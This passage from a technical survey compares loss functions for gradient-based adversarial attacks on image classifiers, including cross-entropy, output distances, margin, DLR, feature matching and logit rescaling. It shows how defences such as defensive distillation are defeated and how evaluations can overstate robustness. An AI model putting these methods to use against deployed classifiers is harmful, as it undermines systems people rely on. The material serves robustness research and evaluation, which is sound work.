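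Even so, output l2, like cross-entropy, can give a failed attack a lower loss than a successful one. In an example with four classes, an attack that gives the target a probability of 0.45 and the others 0.50, 0.05 and 0 fails with a loss of 0.555. An attack that gives the target 0.30 and the others 0.25, 0.25 and 0.20 succeeds, but its loss is 0.655.

### When output l1 and cross-entropy are the same attack

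The output l1 gradient is a positive multiple of the cross-entropy gradient, so its entries have the same signs. PGD with an l-infinity budget uses only those signs, so from the same starting point the two losses produce the same sequence of images. The same is true of attacks that divide the gradient by its length, as PGD usually does under an l2 budget. In both cases, the two losses can differ when p_t is so small that rounding destroys the output l1 gradient.

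Any difference between output l1 and cross-entropy in such an experiment must therefore come from rounding or from something else that varied between the runs, such as the random starting points, and not from the geometry of the losses. Output l2 takes a different path even with sign steps, because its gradient direction is different.

With optimisers that use past gradients, such as Adam, the paths are similar at best. Adam divides each step by a running average of the size of past gradients, which would cancel a constant factor. But 2p_t grows from nearly 0 to as much as 2 during a successful attack, and Adam's average lags behind it.

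### Raw steps and weighted sums

When the length of the gradient matters, output l1 and output l2 have a serious weakness. The table gives the size of the weight on the target's logit for a classifier with two classes, where all three gradients have the same direction:

| Target's probability | Cross-entropy | Output l1 | Output l2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.999 | 0.002 | 0.004 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.18 | 0.324 |
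| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.036 |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 0.002 | 0.000004 |

A targeted attack on a confidently classified image has to start where the target class is very unlikely. Cross-entropy has its largest gradient there, while the l1 and l2 distances on the output have gradients close to zero.

Small raw steps slow the attack, but an attacker can compensate with a larger step size. The problem is harder to fix when the output loss is added to an input distance. Suppose the attack changes a single pixel by δ and minimises δ² + c·L, where L is the output loss. The target's logit starts 8 below the only other logit and gains 16 on it per unit of change, so the attack needs δ just above 0.5. With c = 1, cross-entropy leads to δ = 0.65, which succeeds. With output l1, gradient descent from the original image stops at δ = 0.006, where the small gradient of the output loss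 balances that of the distance term. With output l2, it stops at 0.013. For output l1, a much better solution is at δ = 0.69, where the objective is 0.57 instead of 2.00, but small downhill steps don't reach it because the objective rises before it falls.

Changing the step size or taking the sign of the combined gradient doesn't remove this trap, because the trap is a minimum of the objective itself. The equivalence between output l1 and cross-entropy therefore holds for attacks with a fixed budget and fails for weighted sums. In the example, raising c above about 4.3 lets output l1 escape, but it then settles at δ = 0.78, well beyond the change needed. Cross-entropy with c just above 0.125 ends at a δ just above 0.5. An attacker using output l1 could start with a large c and lower it after reaching the target, but cross-entropy avoids the problem without this adjustment.

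*Minimum Noticeable Difference based Adversarial Privacy Preserving Image Generation* (2022) removes the logarithm from targeted cross-entropy because the target's initial probability may be zero, which would make the loss infinite. The loss is then −p_t, which is output l1 up to constants. This seems a poor choice, because the gradient of −p_t is zero when p_t is zero, so the attack has no direction to follow. Computing cross-entropy from the logits, as −z_t + log Σ_j exp(z_j), keeps the loss finite and the gradient nonzero.

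The output distances behave similarly, though not identically, in training. Janocha and Czarnecki proved that the gradients of both vanish on heavily misclassified examples, and they blamed this for the slow learning they saw with both losses on MNIST. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with output l2 eventually matched one trained with cross-entropy, while output l1 did significantly worse. The MNIST networks trained with either distance also held up well when noise was added to the images. Their explanation is that a single badly misclassified example has an enormous effect on cross-entropy but only a minor one on the output distances. Ignoring a few such examples can be sensible when there are thousands of others to learn from, but an attacker usually has only one image, and it is badly misclassified when measured against the target label.

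### Where cross-entropy goes flat

Cross-entropy has a flat region of its own, at the end of a targeted attack. Since 1 − p_t is the sum of the other probabilities, its gradient with respect to the pixels can also be written as

$$\nabla_x L_{CE}=\sum_{m\neq t}p_m\,(\nabla_x z_m-\nabla_x z_t).$$

Each term pushes one wrong class down and the target up, in proportion to that class's probability. The wrong classes' probabilities add up to 1 − p_t, so the gradient shrinks toward zero as the target's probability, p_t, approaches 1.

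Ozbulak, Gasparyan and colleagues (2020), in *Perturbation Analysis of Gradient-based Adversarial Attacks*, turned this into a theorem about three regions that a targeted attack passes through:

| Region | Approximate gradient of cross-entropy |
|---|---|
| A wrong class r has a probability of at least 0.9 | ∇ₓz_r − ∇ₓz_t |
| No class reaches 0.9 | a weighted sum of ∇ₓz_m − ∇ₓz_t over the wrong classes m, with weights adding up to less than 1 |
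| The target has a probability of at least 0.9 | 0 |

The proof assumes that one exponential is much larger than the others in the first and last of these regions, so softmax puts nearly all its weight on one class. In the first region, cross-entropy both lowers the current class's logit and raises the target's. Ozbulak and colleagues argue that this makes it faster at the start than a loss that only raises the target's logit. The combined weight starts to drop in the middle region, and the gradient disappears in the last.

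The theorem states these results as limits, but they are approximations, and rough ones at the borders between regions. At p_t = 0.9, the weights still add up to 0.1, and their sum does not change abruptly there. The combined weight is exactly 1 − p_t throughout, which explains the same behaviour without any regions. It is at least 0.9 in the first region, between 0.1 and 1 in the middle one and at most 0.1 in the last. The regions are still useful for describing the stages of an attack, and the ImageNet measurements in the same paper also show that the gradient shrinks as the attack goes on.

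The fading gradient does not matter to an attacker who only needs the label, because the attack has already succeeded by the time p_t reaches 0.9. In a weighted sum, it is even useful, because the distance term can then reduce the change to the image with little opposition from the cross-entropy term. It becomes a problem when the attacker wants the target's logit far ahead of the others. With raw gradient steps on a network whose logits respond at a steady rate, each further unit of lead takes about 2.7 times as many steps as the unit before. Ozbulak and colleagues describe this as a limit on the logits that cross-entropy can reach. In exact arithmetic, the lead would keep growing without limit, though ever more slowly, but a computer eventually rounds the gradient to zero.

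Taking the sign of the gradient lets the attack continue for longer, but not indefinitely. Ozbulak and colleagues illustrated this on a toy problem in which a small network separated points on two circles, one inside the other. With plain cross-entropy, the gradient was zero as soon as a point lay in the part of the target region where the network was confident. Taking the sign enlarged the region where the attack could still move, but the gradient was still exactly zero in an area in the middle.

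### The untargeted form is flat at the start

An untargeted attack on cross-entropy tries to increase −log p_y, where y is the true class. The gradient is p − e_y, which is close to zero when the classifier is confident and correct. For the cat photograph it is about (−0.0028, 0.0025, 0.0003), about 350 times smaller than the targeted gradient for "dog". The untargeted loss is therefore nearly flat at the start of the attack, while the targeted loss flattens near the end.

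Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025) derive the same factor in another way in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*. They sort the logits and rewrite the gradient as a sum over the gaps between neighbouring logits. Until an untargeted attack succeeds, the most important term is the one that closes the gap between the two highest logits. Its weight is 1 minus the top class's probability, so in the example its weight is 0.0028.

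A simple remedy is to make the untargeted attack a targeted one. Lee and Chandrakasan (2020), in *Rethinking Empirical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness Using First-Order Attack Methods*, tested this on ordinarily trained networks, with changes of up to 4/255 per pixel. When an untargeted attack failed, they ran it again with the second most likely class as the target. This second run lowered the accuracy of one small CIFAR-10 network from 28.7% to 9.9% under a single gradient-sign step, and from 6.3% to 0.1% under PGD. The untargeted PGD attack had as many random starts as the two PGD runs combined, so the improvement for PGD doesn't come from extra attempts.

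These attacks used only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient alone could not have weakened them. Lee and Chandrakasan attribute the failures to limited numerical precision, which corrupts very small gradients. Choosing a target also aims the attack at one class instead of a mixture of all the wrong ones, which may account for part of the gain.

The flat start can mislead researchers who compare models. In one of Lee and Chandrakasan's tests, a network sixteen times as wide as another appeared 10.1 percentage points more robust under PGD with an l2 budget. The difference fell to 0.4 points after they corrected for the flat loss and for layers without proper derivatives. The same corrections had much less effect on adversarially trained networks, lowering the accuracy of one such network under PGD only from 65.6% to 64.8%.

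### Matching logits or internal features

An attacker can avoid the small gradient at the start of the attack by using the squared l2 distance between logits instead of softmax outputs. The attacker picks a second image that the classifier labels as the target and tries to reproduce its logits zᵍ. The gradient of ‖z − zᵍ‖² with respect to z is 2(z − zᵍ), which is large whenever the logits are far apart, however confident the classifier is. If the cat photograph has logits (8, 2, 0) and a dog photograph has (2, 8, 0), the gradient is (12, −12, 0).

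The disadvantage is that the attack has to match more than the label requires. The logits (5, 11, 3) give exactly the same probabilities as (2, 8, 0), yet the squared distance between them is 27. An attack that minimizes this loss may use part of its perturbation budget to correct differences that don't affect the label.

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, applied the idea deeper inside the network. They took a source image and a "guide" image from another class and looked for an image x′ that solves

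$$\text{minimise}\quad\lVert\phi_k(x')-\phi_k(x_g)\rVert_2^2\quad\text{with}\quad\lVert x'-x\rVert_\infty\le\varepsilon,$$

where φ_k is the vector of values that the network computes at layer k and x_g is the guide. A budget of 10 on the scale from 0 to 255 was usually enough, and the changes were barely visible.

This objective does not include the class label, but the altered image usually gets the guide's label anyway, because its features at layer k are nearly the same as the guide's and the later layers compute the logits from φ_k alone. Sabour and colleagues tried 100 random pairs of ImageNet photographs on CaffeNet, a network similar to AlexNet, and matched features at a layer near the output. The altered image took the guide's class in 95 cases and never kept its original class. On other networks, between 97% and 100% of altered images took the guide's class. The altered image's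 features were often closer to the guide's than those of any other training image in the guide's class.

*LOTS about Attacking Deep Features* (2016) uses the same Euclidean loss and lets the attacker choose any feature vector as the target, even one that no real image produces. These attacks are more narrowly targeted than attacks that aim for a class, since they try to match the representation of a particular image. Again, this is more than an attacker needs if only the label matters.

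Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, kept the l2 distance on the probabilities but chose an easier goal than e_t. They set the target's entry to 1.5 times the highest probability, left the others as they were, and rescaled the vector to add up to one. For the cat photograph, the goal is then about 0.40 for cat, 0.60 for dog and almost zero for ship. They hoped that keeping the other classes in order would require smaller changes to the image.

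With the easier goal, the loss is still nearly flat at the start. For the cat photograph, the gradient is about (0.0063, −0.0059, −0.0004), which is smaller than with e_t. This problem affected Baluja and Fischer less because they trained a second network to turn any input into an adversarial example, rather than optimising each image separately. The images that produced a useful gradient could therefore influence how the network treated the rest. On MNIST, their three designs reached the target for 62% to 69% of images with a heavy weight on the input distance, and for 89% to 96% with a tenth of that weight. These results show that an l2 loss on the output can work, but not how it compares with cross-entropy, which they did not try.

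### The missing comparison

No published experiment seems to compare output l1, output l2 and cross-entropy in targeted attacks on the same models. The closest is Carlini and Wagner's comparison of seven candidate losses, which includes max(0.5 − p_t, 0). The gradient of this loss is half that of output l1 until the target's probability p_t reaches 0.5, and zero after that.

*Effects of Loss Functions And Target Representations on Adversarial Robustness* (Saito and Roy, 2018) studies how the choice of training loss affects a network's robustness to attack. Saito and Roy trained one network with cross-entropy and another with the mean squared error between the softmax probabilities and the correct label's vector, which is the squared l2 distance on the output, up to a constant factor. When an attack had a built-in cross-entropy loss, they replaced it with squared error to attack the second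 network. On CIFAR-10, targeted PGD with a budget of 0.1 per pixel succeeded every time on the network trained with cross-entropy and 44% of the time on the one trained with squared error.

Saito and Roy attribute the difference to robustness. But the training loss and the attack loss changed together, so the weaker results may be due to a weaker attack. In their experiments, repeated gradient-sign steps succeeded on 62% of images at a budget of 0.2 and on only 66% at 0.4, although changing every pixel by 0.4 is enough to wash out most of a photograph. On an ordinary network, success should approach 100% at such budgets, so the plateau suggests that the search stalled. Running targeted cross-entropy on the network trained with squared error, from the same starting points, would have distinguished between the two explanations.

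## Losses on logits: logit, margin and scale-free losses

Output l1, output l2 and cross-entropy are all computed from the softmax probabilities, and their flat regions come from softmax. An attacker can avoid those regions by computing the loss from the logits directly. The simplest such loss is the logit loss,

$$L_{logit}=-z_t,\qquad \nabla_z L_{logit}=-e_t .$$

Its gradient with respect to the logits always has length 1, so it does not shrink at the start or end of an attack.

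The logit loss ignores every class except the target. Suppose the cat photograph has logits (8, 2, 0) for cat, dog and ship, and the attacker wants "dog". A change that makes the animal look furrier might bring the logits to (13, 6, 0). The logit loss improves from −2 to −6, but dog is now 7 behind cat instead of 6. The value of the loss also doesn't show whether the attack has succeeded, since a target logit of 6 is enough only if every other logit is below 6. In a weighted sum with an input distance, the logit loss keeps pushing the target logit up after the label has changed.

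### The margin loss and kappa

Carlini and Wagner's margin loss compares the target with the strongest other class:

$$L_{margin}=\max\Big(\max_{i\neq t}z_i-z_t,\;-\kappa\Big).$$

If r is the class with the highest logit apart from the target, the gradient is

$$\nabla_z L_{margin}=\begin{cases}e_r-e_t&\text{if the target leads by less than }\kappa\\ 0&\text{if it leads by more.}\end{cases}$$

For the cat photograph, the loss is 6 and the gradient is (1, −1, 0). The gradient becomes zero once dog's logit equals cat's if κ = 0, or once dog's logit is 5 higher than any other if κ = 5.

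A difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so a lead of κ makes the target at least e^κ times as likely as any other class. For κ = 5, that is 148 times. This does not fix the target's confidence score, which can be as low as

$$p_t=\frac{1}{1+(K-1)e^{-\kappa}}$$

if all the other classes are equally likely. With κ = 5, the minimum is 0.94 for 10 classes and only 0.13 for 1,000. Attackers mostly raise κ to make their images transfer to other models.

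The margin loss depends only on the target logit and the largest other logit. Gradient descent on it can therefore oscillate when two wrong classes have nearly equal logits, for the same reason that it oscillates on the l-infinity norm. If the logits are (5, 4.9, 3) and the target is the third class, the margin gradient is (1, 0, −1). A step lowers the first logit and may leave the second as the largest, so the next step has to lower that one instead. The cross-entropy gradient is (0.49, 0.44, −0.93), so a step lowers both together.

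Carlini and Wagner also tried a margin between probabilities, p_r − p_t. It has the same sign as the margin between logits, but its derivative with respect to the target's logit is −p_t(1 + p_r − p_t). If the model is confident in its original prediction when the attack starts, this is about −2p_t, as small as the derivative of output l1. Such a small gradient makes the attack less reliable. With the tanh substitution, it reached a random target for 44% of MNIST images, compared with all of them when it used the margin between logits.

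### When a low loss means success

The classifier outputs the target exactly when z_t is higher than every other logit, which is the same as a negative margin. Cross-entropy has no such threshold, which is why it can be lower for a failed attack than for a successful one. The sign of the margin separates the two cases:

| Target's probability | Highest other probability | Cross-entropy | Margin | Target reached |
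|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.92 | 0.12 | no |
| 0.30 | 0.25 | 1.20 | −0.18 | yes |

A sufficiently low or high cross-entropy does show whether the attack has succeeded. If it is below log 2, the target has a probability above one half and the attack has succeeded. If it is above log K, where K is the number of classes, the target's probability is below 1/K, so some other class must be more likely and the attack has failed. Between those limits, which are 0.69 and 2.30 for 10 classes and 0.69 and 6.91 for 1,000, the attack may have succeeded or failed. With two classes, the limits coincide and this uncertain range disappears.

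Recent work on this mismatch mostly concerns untargeted attacks, which try to raise the cross-entropy of the true class. Robey, Latorre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game*, constructed a counterexample from two probability vectors, with the first class as the true one:

$$A=\Big(\tfrac1K+\epsilon,\;\tfrac1K-\epsilon,\;\tfrac1K,\dots,\tfrac1K\Big),\qquad B=\big(0.5-\epsilon,\;0.5+\epsilon,\;0,\dots,0\big).$$

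(Here ε is a small number, not the attack's budget.) With K = 10 and ε = 0.01, A has a cross-entropy of 2.21 and B has 0.71. An untargeted attacker who maximises cross-entropy prefers A, which the model still classifies correctly, to B, which it misclassifies.

The counterexample also applies to targeted attacks if the first class is the target instead. Then A succeeds and B fails, but an attacker who minimises cross-entropy prefers B.

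Robey and colleagues also proved that the margin doesn't have this problem. If the maximum of z_j − z_y over all wrong classes j and all images within the budget is positive, it gives an adversarial example, and if it is zero or less, none exists. This guarantee needs the true maximum, which gradient methods may not find on a neural network. The paper's attack runs one search for each wrong class and keeps the best result. The attack is untargeted overall, even though each search aims at one class, because it only needs the model to predict any wrong class.

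The mismatch also occurs on trained networks. *Sequential Difference Maximization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) compares two altered versions of one CIFAR-10 image, both within 8/255 of the original. In the first, the true class had a probability of 30.25% and the next class 20.24%, so the attack had failed. In the second, the true class had 34.74% but another class had 57.45%, so the attack had succeeded. Cross-entropy was higher for the failure (1.196) than for the success (1.057). One pair of images can't show how often this happens.

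Liu and colleagues propose an untargeted attack that first lowers the true class's probability, then lowers the probabilities of the weaker wrong classes one at a time so that the strongest wrong class gains probability. They argue that a margin or DLR loss is more likely to get stuck because it pushes in two directions at once. Across two datasets and five defences that use adversarial training, the average error rate was 3.77 percentage points higher with their attack than with the margin loss and 1.57 points higher than with DLR. Since the new losses are functions of probabilities, they could still run into rounding on a network with very large logits.

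Even the margin loss can mislead when it is used to rank classifiers. *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* (Le, Dao and colleagues, 2025) studies the highest average loss that an attacker can cause by altering a dataset within a limited budget. It proves that this average is guaranteed to rank classifiers in the same order as robust accuracy only if the loss is essentially a count of errors. Cross-entropy, margin and DLR losses all fail this condition.

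For example, one classifier under attack might be wrong by a margin of 0.1 on 99 images and right by a margin of 100 on one, while a second is right by 0.5 on all 100. Their average margin losses are −0.90 and −0.50, so the first looks better although it gets only 1% of the images right. The margin can still be used to judge a single attacked image, but an evaluation should count successful attacks rather than average their losses. The paper deals with untargeted errors, but the same arithmetic applies to an average over targeted attacks.

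### Defensive distillation

Defensive distillation shows how much can depend on the way an attacker computes the loss. During training, the defender divides the logits by a temperature T, often 100, before the softmax, and removes the division when the network is in use. To produce confident probabilities despite the division, the network learns logits about T times larger than usual. Carlini and Wagner found that the absolute values of the logits summed to 5.8 on average in an ordinary network and 482 in one distilled at T = 100.

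Without the division, softmax turns these logits into probabilities of almost exactly 1 and 0. In 32-bit arithmetic, a class's probability rounds to zero once its logit is about 104 below the highest. The gradients that earlier attacks computed also rounded to zero, so the attacks never moved from their starting point and missed adversarial examples that still existed.

Carlini and Wagner's attacks still succeeded every time on distilled networks because the margin loss doesn't use softmax. For random targets, distillation raised the mean l2 distance from 1.76 to 2.2 on MNIST and from 0.33 to 0.60 on CIFAR-10. Carlini and Wagner call this a marginal benefit, which is fair for MNIST but slightly understates the change on CIFAR-10, where the distance nearly doubled. On MNIST, they also varied the temperature from 1 to 100 and found almost no correlation (−0.05) between temperature and the distance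 needed, although attacks had failed more often at higher temperatures in the original tests.

An attack that uses logits can still fail if it gives weight to irrelevant classes. JSMA, an older attack that changes a few pixels at a time, has a version that works on logits. It looks for pixels that raise the target's logit and lower the sum of all the others. If a pixel would raise the target's logit by 10 but also raise the least likely class's logit by 15, the attack may not select it, even though that class has no chance of becoming the label. Distillation makes such irrelevant differences larger, and Carlini and Wagner attribute the attack's failure to this. The margin loss avoids the problem because it does not depend on the trailing classes.

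### Would a stable cross-entropy have failed?

Targeted cross-entropy would almost certainly not have failed for the same reason if it were computed in a numerically stable way. Its gradient with respect to the logits is p − e_t, which is large when the target is unlikely. Suppose distillation multiplies the cat photograph's logits by 100, to (800, 200, 0). Dog's probability rounds to zero, but p − e_t is (1, −1, 0), the same as the gradient of the margin loss. The cross-entropy computed from the logits is 600, which is also the margin.

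The zero gradient appears when a program computes the probabilities first and then takes the logarithm. Backpropagation through softmax multiplies by p_t, which has rounded to zero. The derivative of the logarithm, 1/p_t, would normally cancel this factor, but it can't when p_t is zero. The result is a zero gradient or an invalid number, depending on how the program guards against division by zero.

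Carlini and Wagner did not test the stable form, but they found that dividing the logits by T before softmax repaired the L-BFGS attack of Szegedy and colleagues, which used targeted cross-entropy. This supports the view that the arithmetic was at fault. The same division did not repair the fast gradient sign method, which takes a single large step, and they could not explain why. That method was already weak, reaching a random target for only 42% of images even on an ordinary MNIST network.

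On a network with such large logits, stable cross-entropy is nearly the same as the margin loss with κ = 0. Its gradient stays at full strength until the target takes the lead, then fades within a few units of logit. An attacker who wants a larger lead would still need a margin loss with a higher κ, and would have to choose κ to suit the scale of the logits, because a lead of 5 on logits a hundred times larger is equivalent to a lead of 0.05 on the original ones.

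Stable arithmetic doesn't fix the vanishing gradient in an untargeted attack, because the gradient, p − e_y, is itself close to zero when the network is confident. In 32-bit arithmetic, the true class's probability typically rounds to exactly 1 once its logit is about 17 ahead, and its entry in the gradient becomes zero. The other entries stay nonzero at larger gaps, but the gradient no longer has a component that lowers the true class's logit.

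### Rescaling the logits

Croce and Hein demonstrated this weakness on a defended CIFAR-10 network. They ran 100 steps of untargeted PGD with cross-entropy on 1,000 test images, with a budget of 0.031 per pixel, and divided the network's logits by 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number never changes the predicted label, so the four classifiers are equally robust. With the original logits, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack was ineffective. Dividing the logits restored the gradient and gave a much lower, more accurate estimate of robustness.

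Rescaling also changes where cross-entropy pushes. If the attacker multiplies the logits by a factor α, the gradient of targeted cross-entropy with respect to the original logits is

$$\alpha\,\big(p^{(\alpha)}-e_t\big),\qquad p^{(\alpha)}=\mathrm{softmax}(\alpha z).$$

When α is large, the leading class has nearly all the probability, so the gradient points in the same direction as the margin loss's gradient. When α is close to zero, every class has a probability near 1/K, so the attack pushes the target up and all the other classes down about equally. For the cat photograph with α = 0.01, the bracket is (0.35, −0.67, 0.32), which pushes ship down almost as hard as cat even though ship already scores below the target. An untargeted attack likewise pushes all the wrong classes up about equally if α is too small, but its gradient vanishes if α is too large.

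The best factor by which to multiply the logits depends on the network. *Evaluating the Robustness of Geometry-Aware Instance-Reweighted Adversarial Training* (Hitaj, Pagnotta and colleagues, 2021) tested GAIRAT, a CIFAR-10 defence that gives more weight in training to images near a class boundary. Its reported accuracy under 20 steps of untargeted PGD was 53.76%. Multiplying the logits by 10 lowered this to 43.89%. The same change weakened the attack on two networks trained by other methods, raising accuracy from 46.73% to 52.61% on one and from 46.79% to 68.63% on the other.

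Hitaj and colleagues say that multiplying the logits restored GAIRAT's gradients. This is probably not the full explanation, because larger logits normally make the untargeted gradient smaller. A better explanation may be that GAIRAT's probabilities were too even, so the larger factor concentrated the attack on the strongest wrong class. Rescaling also requires the attacker to tune the factor for each network. Among factors from 0.01 to 100, 10 worked best for GAIRAT and 1 worked best for the other two networks.

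### Why the margin loss still depends on scale

Multiplying the logits by α multiplies the margin and its gradient with respect to the pixels by α, so the gradient's direction stays the same. PGD with sign steps therefore produces the same images at any scale, unless the numbers become too large or small for the computer to represent. Croce and Hein warn that a defender could in principle use such extreme rescaling to hide the gradient.

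Other attacks are more sensitive to the scale of the logits. If the logits are multiplied by α, plain gradient steps become α times larger. In a weighted sum, the attacker has to divide c by α to keep the same balance with the input distance, and multiply κ by α to require an equivalent lead. Carlini and Wagner's binary search over c makes the first correction automatically, but their attack does not adjust κ.

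### The DLR loss

The Difference of Logits Ratio, or DLR, removes the scale by dividing one difference of logits by another. Let π₁, π₂, π₃ and so on be the classes in order from the highest logit to the lowest. The untargeted form, which the attacker maximises, is

$$DLR=\frac{\max_{i\neq y}z_i-z_y}{z_{\pi_1}-z_{\pi_3}}.$$

Multiplying every logit by α multiplies both differences by α, and adding a constant to every logit changes neither, so the loss stays the same. For a correctly classified image, the loss lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive only when the label changes. The denominator uses the third-highest logit because the second-highest would make the loss useless. The loss would be −1 for every correctly classified image, since the numerator is then the second-highest logit minus the highest.

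In the targeted form, the difference in the numerator is between the true class and the target. Written so that the attacker minimises it, as with the other losses here, Croce and Hein's targeted DLR is

$$L_{DLR}=\frac{z_y-z_t}{z_{\pi_1}-\tfrac12\,(z_{\pi_3}+z_{\pi_4})}.$$

They say only that they changed the denominator to keep the loss from being constant. With the old denominator, this would happen when the true class has the highest logit and the target has the third-highest. The numerator and denominator would both be z_y − z_t, so their ratio would be 1 however close the target came, and its gradient would be zero. Using the fourth-highest logit alone would cause the same problem for a target in fourth place. Averaging the third- and fourth-highest logits avoids both cases.

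For example, suppose the logits are (8, 5, 2, 0), the first class is the true class and the third is the target. Raising the target's logit to 2.5 leaves the old ratio at 1, but the new loss falls from 0.857 to 0.815. The new denominator requires at least four classes.

The gradient follows from the quotient rule. Let D be the denominator, and suppose the true class has the highest logit and the target the second-highest. Then

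$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_y}=\frac{1-L}{D},\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_t}=-\frac1D,\qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{\pi_3}}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{\pi_4}}=\frac{L}{2D}.$$

Adding a fourth class, truck, to the cat photograph gives the logits (8, 2, 0, −2). With dog as the target, the gradients are:

| Loss | Cat | Dog (target) | Ship | Truck |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.997 | −0.998 | 0.0003 | 0.00005 |
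| Logit | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Margin | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Targeted DLR | 0.037 | −0.111 | 0.037 | 0.037 |

The smaller numbers in the DLR row don't matter for sign steps, but the proportions are different. DLR pushes ship and truck down as hard as cat, because lowering the third and fourth logits makes the denominator larger and the ratio smaller. Classes ranked below fourth have no effect unless one is the target or the true class.

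When the target is unlikely, the denominator also makes a descent step raise the true class's logit. The derivative with respect to that logit has the same sign as z_t − ½(z_π₃ + z_π₄), which is negative for any target clearly below the third and fourth places. Raising the logit then lowers the loss because it increases the denominator by a greater proportion than the numerator. With truck as the target, the DLR gradient is (−0.012, 0, 0.062, −0.049), so the attack raises cat a little as it raises truck. The effect is larger for a target ranked far down ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Whether it weakens attacks in practice is unclear, but the margin loss doesn't have this problem.

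Targeted DLR can also be negative when the attack has missed its target, because its sign depends only on whether the target's logit exceeds the true class's. If the true class has a logit of 3, the target 4 and another class 6, the loss is negative but the model predicts the other class. The original loss was sufficient for Croce and Hein, who used several targets only to find any misclassification. An attacker who needs one particular label can replace z_y in the numerator with the highest logit apart from the target's. The loss is then the margin divided by D, and it is negative exactly when the attack succeeds.

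### Normalising the output

Other researchers keep cross-entropy, or something close to it, and fix the scale before applying softmax. Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Misclassifications of Robust Neural Networks to Enhance Adversarial Attacks*, divide the logits by the largest absolute value among them:

$$\hat z=\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\alpha\,\frac{z}{\max_i|z_i|}\right).$$

The attacker chooses α, and the network's own scale no longer matters. But adding a constant to every logit changes the result, even though it changes neither the label nor the ordinary probabilities. For example, the logits (8, 2, 0) become (1, 0.25, 0) before multiplication by α, while (108, 102, 100) become about (1, 0.94, 0.93).

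Schwinn and colleagues wanted to handle small logits as well as large ones. Among 19 defended CIFAR-10 networks, they found two whose logits were so close to zero that no prediction had a confidence above 0.51. On one of these, accuracy was 52.34% under an untargeted cross-entropy attack and 18.29% when the attack also normalised the logits. Replacing cross-entropy with an l2 distance between the probabilities and the true label's vector barely changed this (18.13%). Adding random noise to the output, which was meant to make the attack try more classes, lowered accuracy to 7.54%.

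On the same network, the attack left an accuracy of 47.78% with the margin loss and 21.33% with DLR. A uniform change of scale would not affect the attack's sign steps, so DLR's scale invariance doesn't explain the difference unless rounding had damaged the margin loss's gradient. Otherwise, DLR's denominator must have sent the search in a better direction. The margin loss was slightly stronger than DLR on 16 of the 19 networks, so this result doesn't generalise.

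Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Scale-Invariant Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, remove the scale inside the network's last layer. That layer computes each logit from a vector of image features h and a vector of weights for the class:

$$z_k=\lVert W_k\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert\cos\theta_k+b_k,$$

where θ_k is the angle between the two vectors and b_k is a constant. The attack applies softmax to the cosines, multiplied by a fixed factor, and uses cross-entropy on the result. On an adversarially trained network, the success of ordinary untargeted PGD changed considerably as they multiplied the logits by factors from 0.001 to 1,000, while their attack remained stable.

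The cosines always lie between −1 and 1, so a defender can't inflate them. But the class with the highest cosine is not always the predicted class, because the cosines leave out the lengths of the weight vectors and the constants b_k. A class with a much longer weight vector than another can have the higher logit despite a lower cosine. An attack can therefore give the target the highest cosine and still fail to change the label. The attacker also has to choose the fixed factor, which, like α, determines how strongly the attack concentrates on the leading classes.

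## White-box comparisons of the losses

Published results on targeted cross-entropy conflict, partly because the research groups measured different things. Carlini and Wagner call it the worst loss they tested, while Ozbulak and colleagues found that it reached the target in the fewest steps and with the smallest l2 change.

### Seven losses on MNIST

Carlini and Wagner tested their seven candidate losses on 1,000 random MNIST instances, combining each loss with each of three ways of keeping the pixels valid. Each attack minimised a weighted sum of the l2 distance and the loss. The table gives the mean l2 distance for random targets, with the success rate in brackets where it was below 100%. Softplus is log(1 + eᵐ), a smooth version of max(m, 0).

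| Loss | tanh substitution | Clipping inside the objective | Clipping after each step |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1: cross-entropy | 4.35 | 5.21 | 4.11 |
| f2: margin between probabilities | 3.22 (44%) | 8.99 (63%) | 15.06 (74%) |
| f3: softplus of f2's margin | 3.47 (44%) | 9.55 (63%) | 15.84 (74%) |
| f4: max(0.5 − p_t, 0) | 4.03 (55%) | 7.49 (71%) | 7.60 (71%) |
| f5: a logarithm of p_t | 3.58 | 4.20 | 3.47 |
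| f6: margin between logits | 3.47 | 4.11 | 3.41 |
| f7: softplus of f6's margin | 3.53 | 4.14 | 3.43 |

Cross-entropy succeeded every time, but its mean distance was 18% to 34% larger than that of the margin between logits across all three choices of target (easiest, random and hardest) and all three ways of handling the pixels. It was the worst of the four losses that never failed. f2, f3 and f4 did far worse, missing at least a quarter of the random targets. The paper's description of cross-entropy as the worst performer does not account for these failures.

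The differences between f5, f6 and f7 are too small to interpret. The table omits the standard deviations mentioned in its caption. The paper also states that the losses ranked in the same order on CIFAR-10, but doesn't give the figures.

Two of the formulas can't be right as printed. The paper gives f1 as 1 minus the cross-entropy, and an attack that minimised this would make the target less likely. Since f1 reached the target every time, the experiment must have used the opposite sign. The formula for f5 is −log(2p_t − 2), but 2p_t − 2 is never positive, so the logarithm is undefined. The simplest correction, −log(2p_t), differs from cross-entropy only by a constant and should have given nearly the same distances as f1. With clipping after each step, however, the distance was 3.47 for f5 and 4.11 for f1, so the experiment must have used a different formula for at least one of them. The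 results for f6 and f7 don't have this problem.

### Why cross-entropy needed larger changes

Carlini and Wagner attribute the weak results to how the target's probability rises during an attack. For the first 1,000 test images of MNIST and CIFAR-10, they moved in a straight line from each original image to its adversarial version. Along this line the target's logit rose almost linearly (correlation above 0.9), so its probability followed an S-shaped curve, nearly flat at the start and steep near the class boundary.

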